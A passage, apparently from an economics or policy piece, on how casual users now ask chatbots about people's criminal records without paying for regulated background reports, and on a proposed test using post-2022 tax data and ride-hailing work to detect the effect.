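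Casual users, such as a landlord with one flat, someone going on a date or a parent at a child's school, would seldom have paid for a background report. They can now ask a chatbot about a person's record, though it may refuse. Researchers have not measured how many people ask such questions or how they act on the answers. The person they ask about also gets no report to dispute.

Researchers could look for the effect by repeating the seven-year test on tax data from after 2022. Ride-hailing work is the best place to start because a clean report made a clear difference there. If platforms or their contractors also start searching the web, the jump in year seven should shrink. If it stays the same size, that would suggest the companies still rely on the regulated report.
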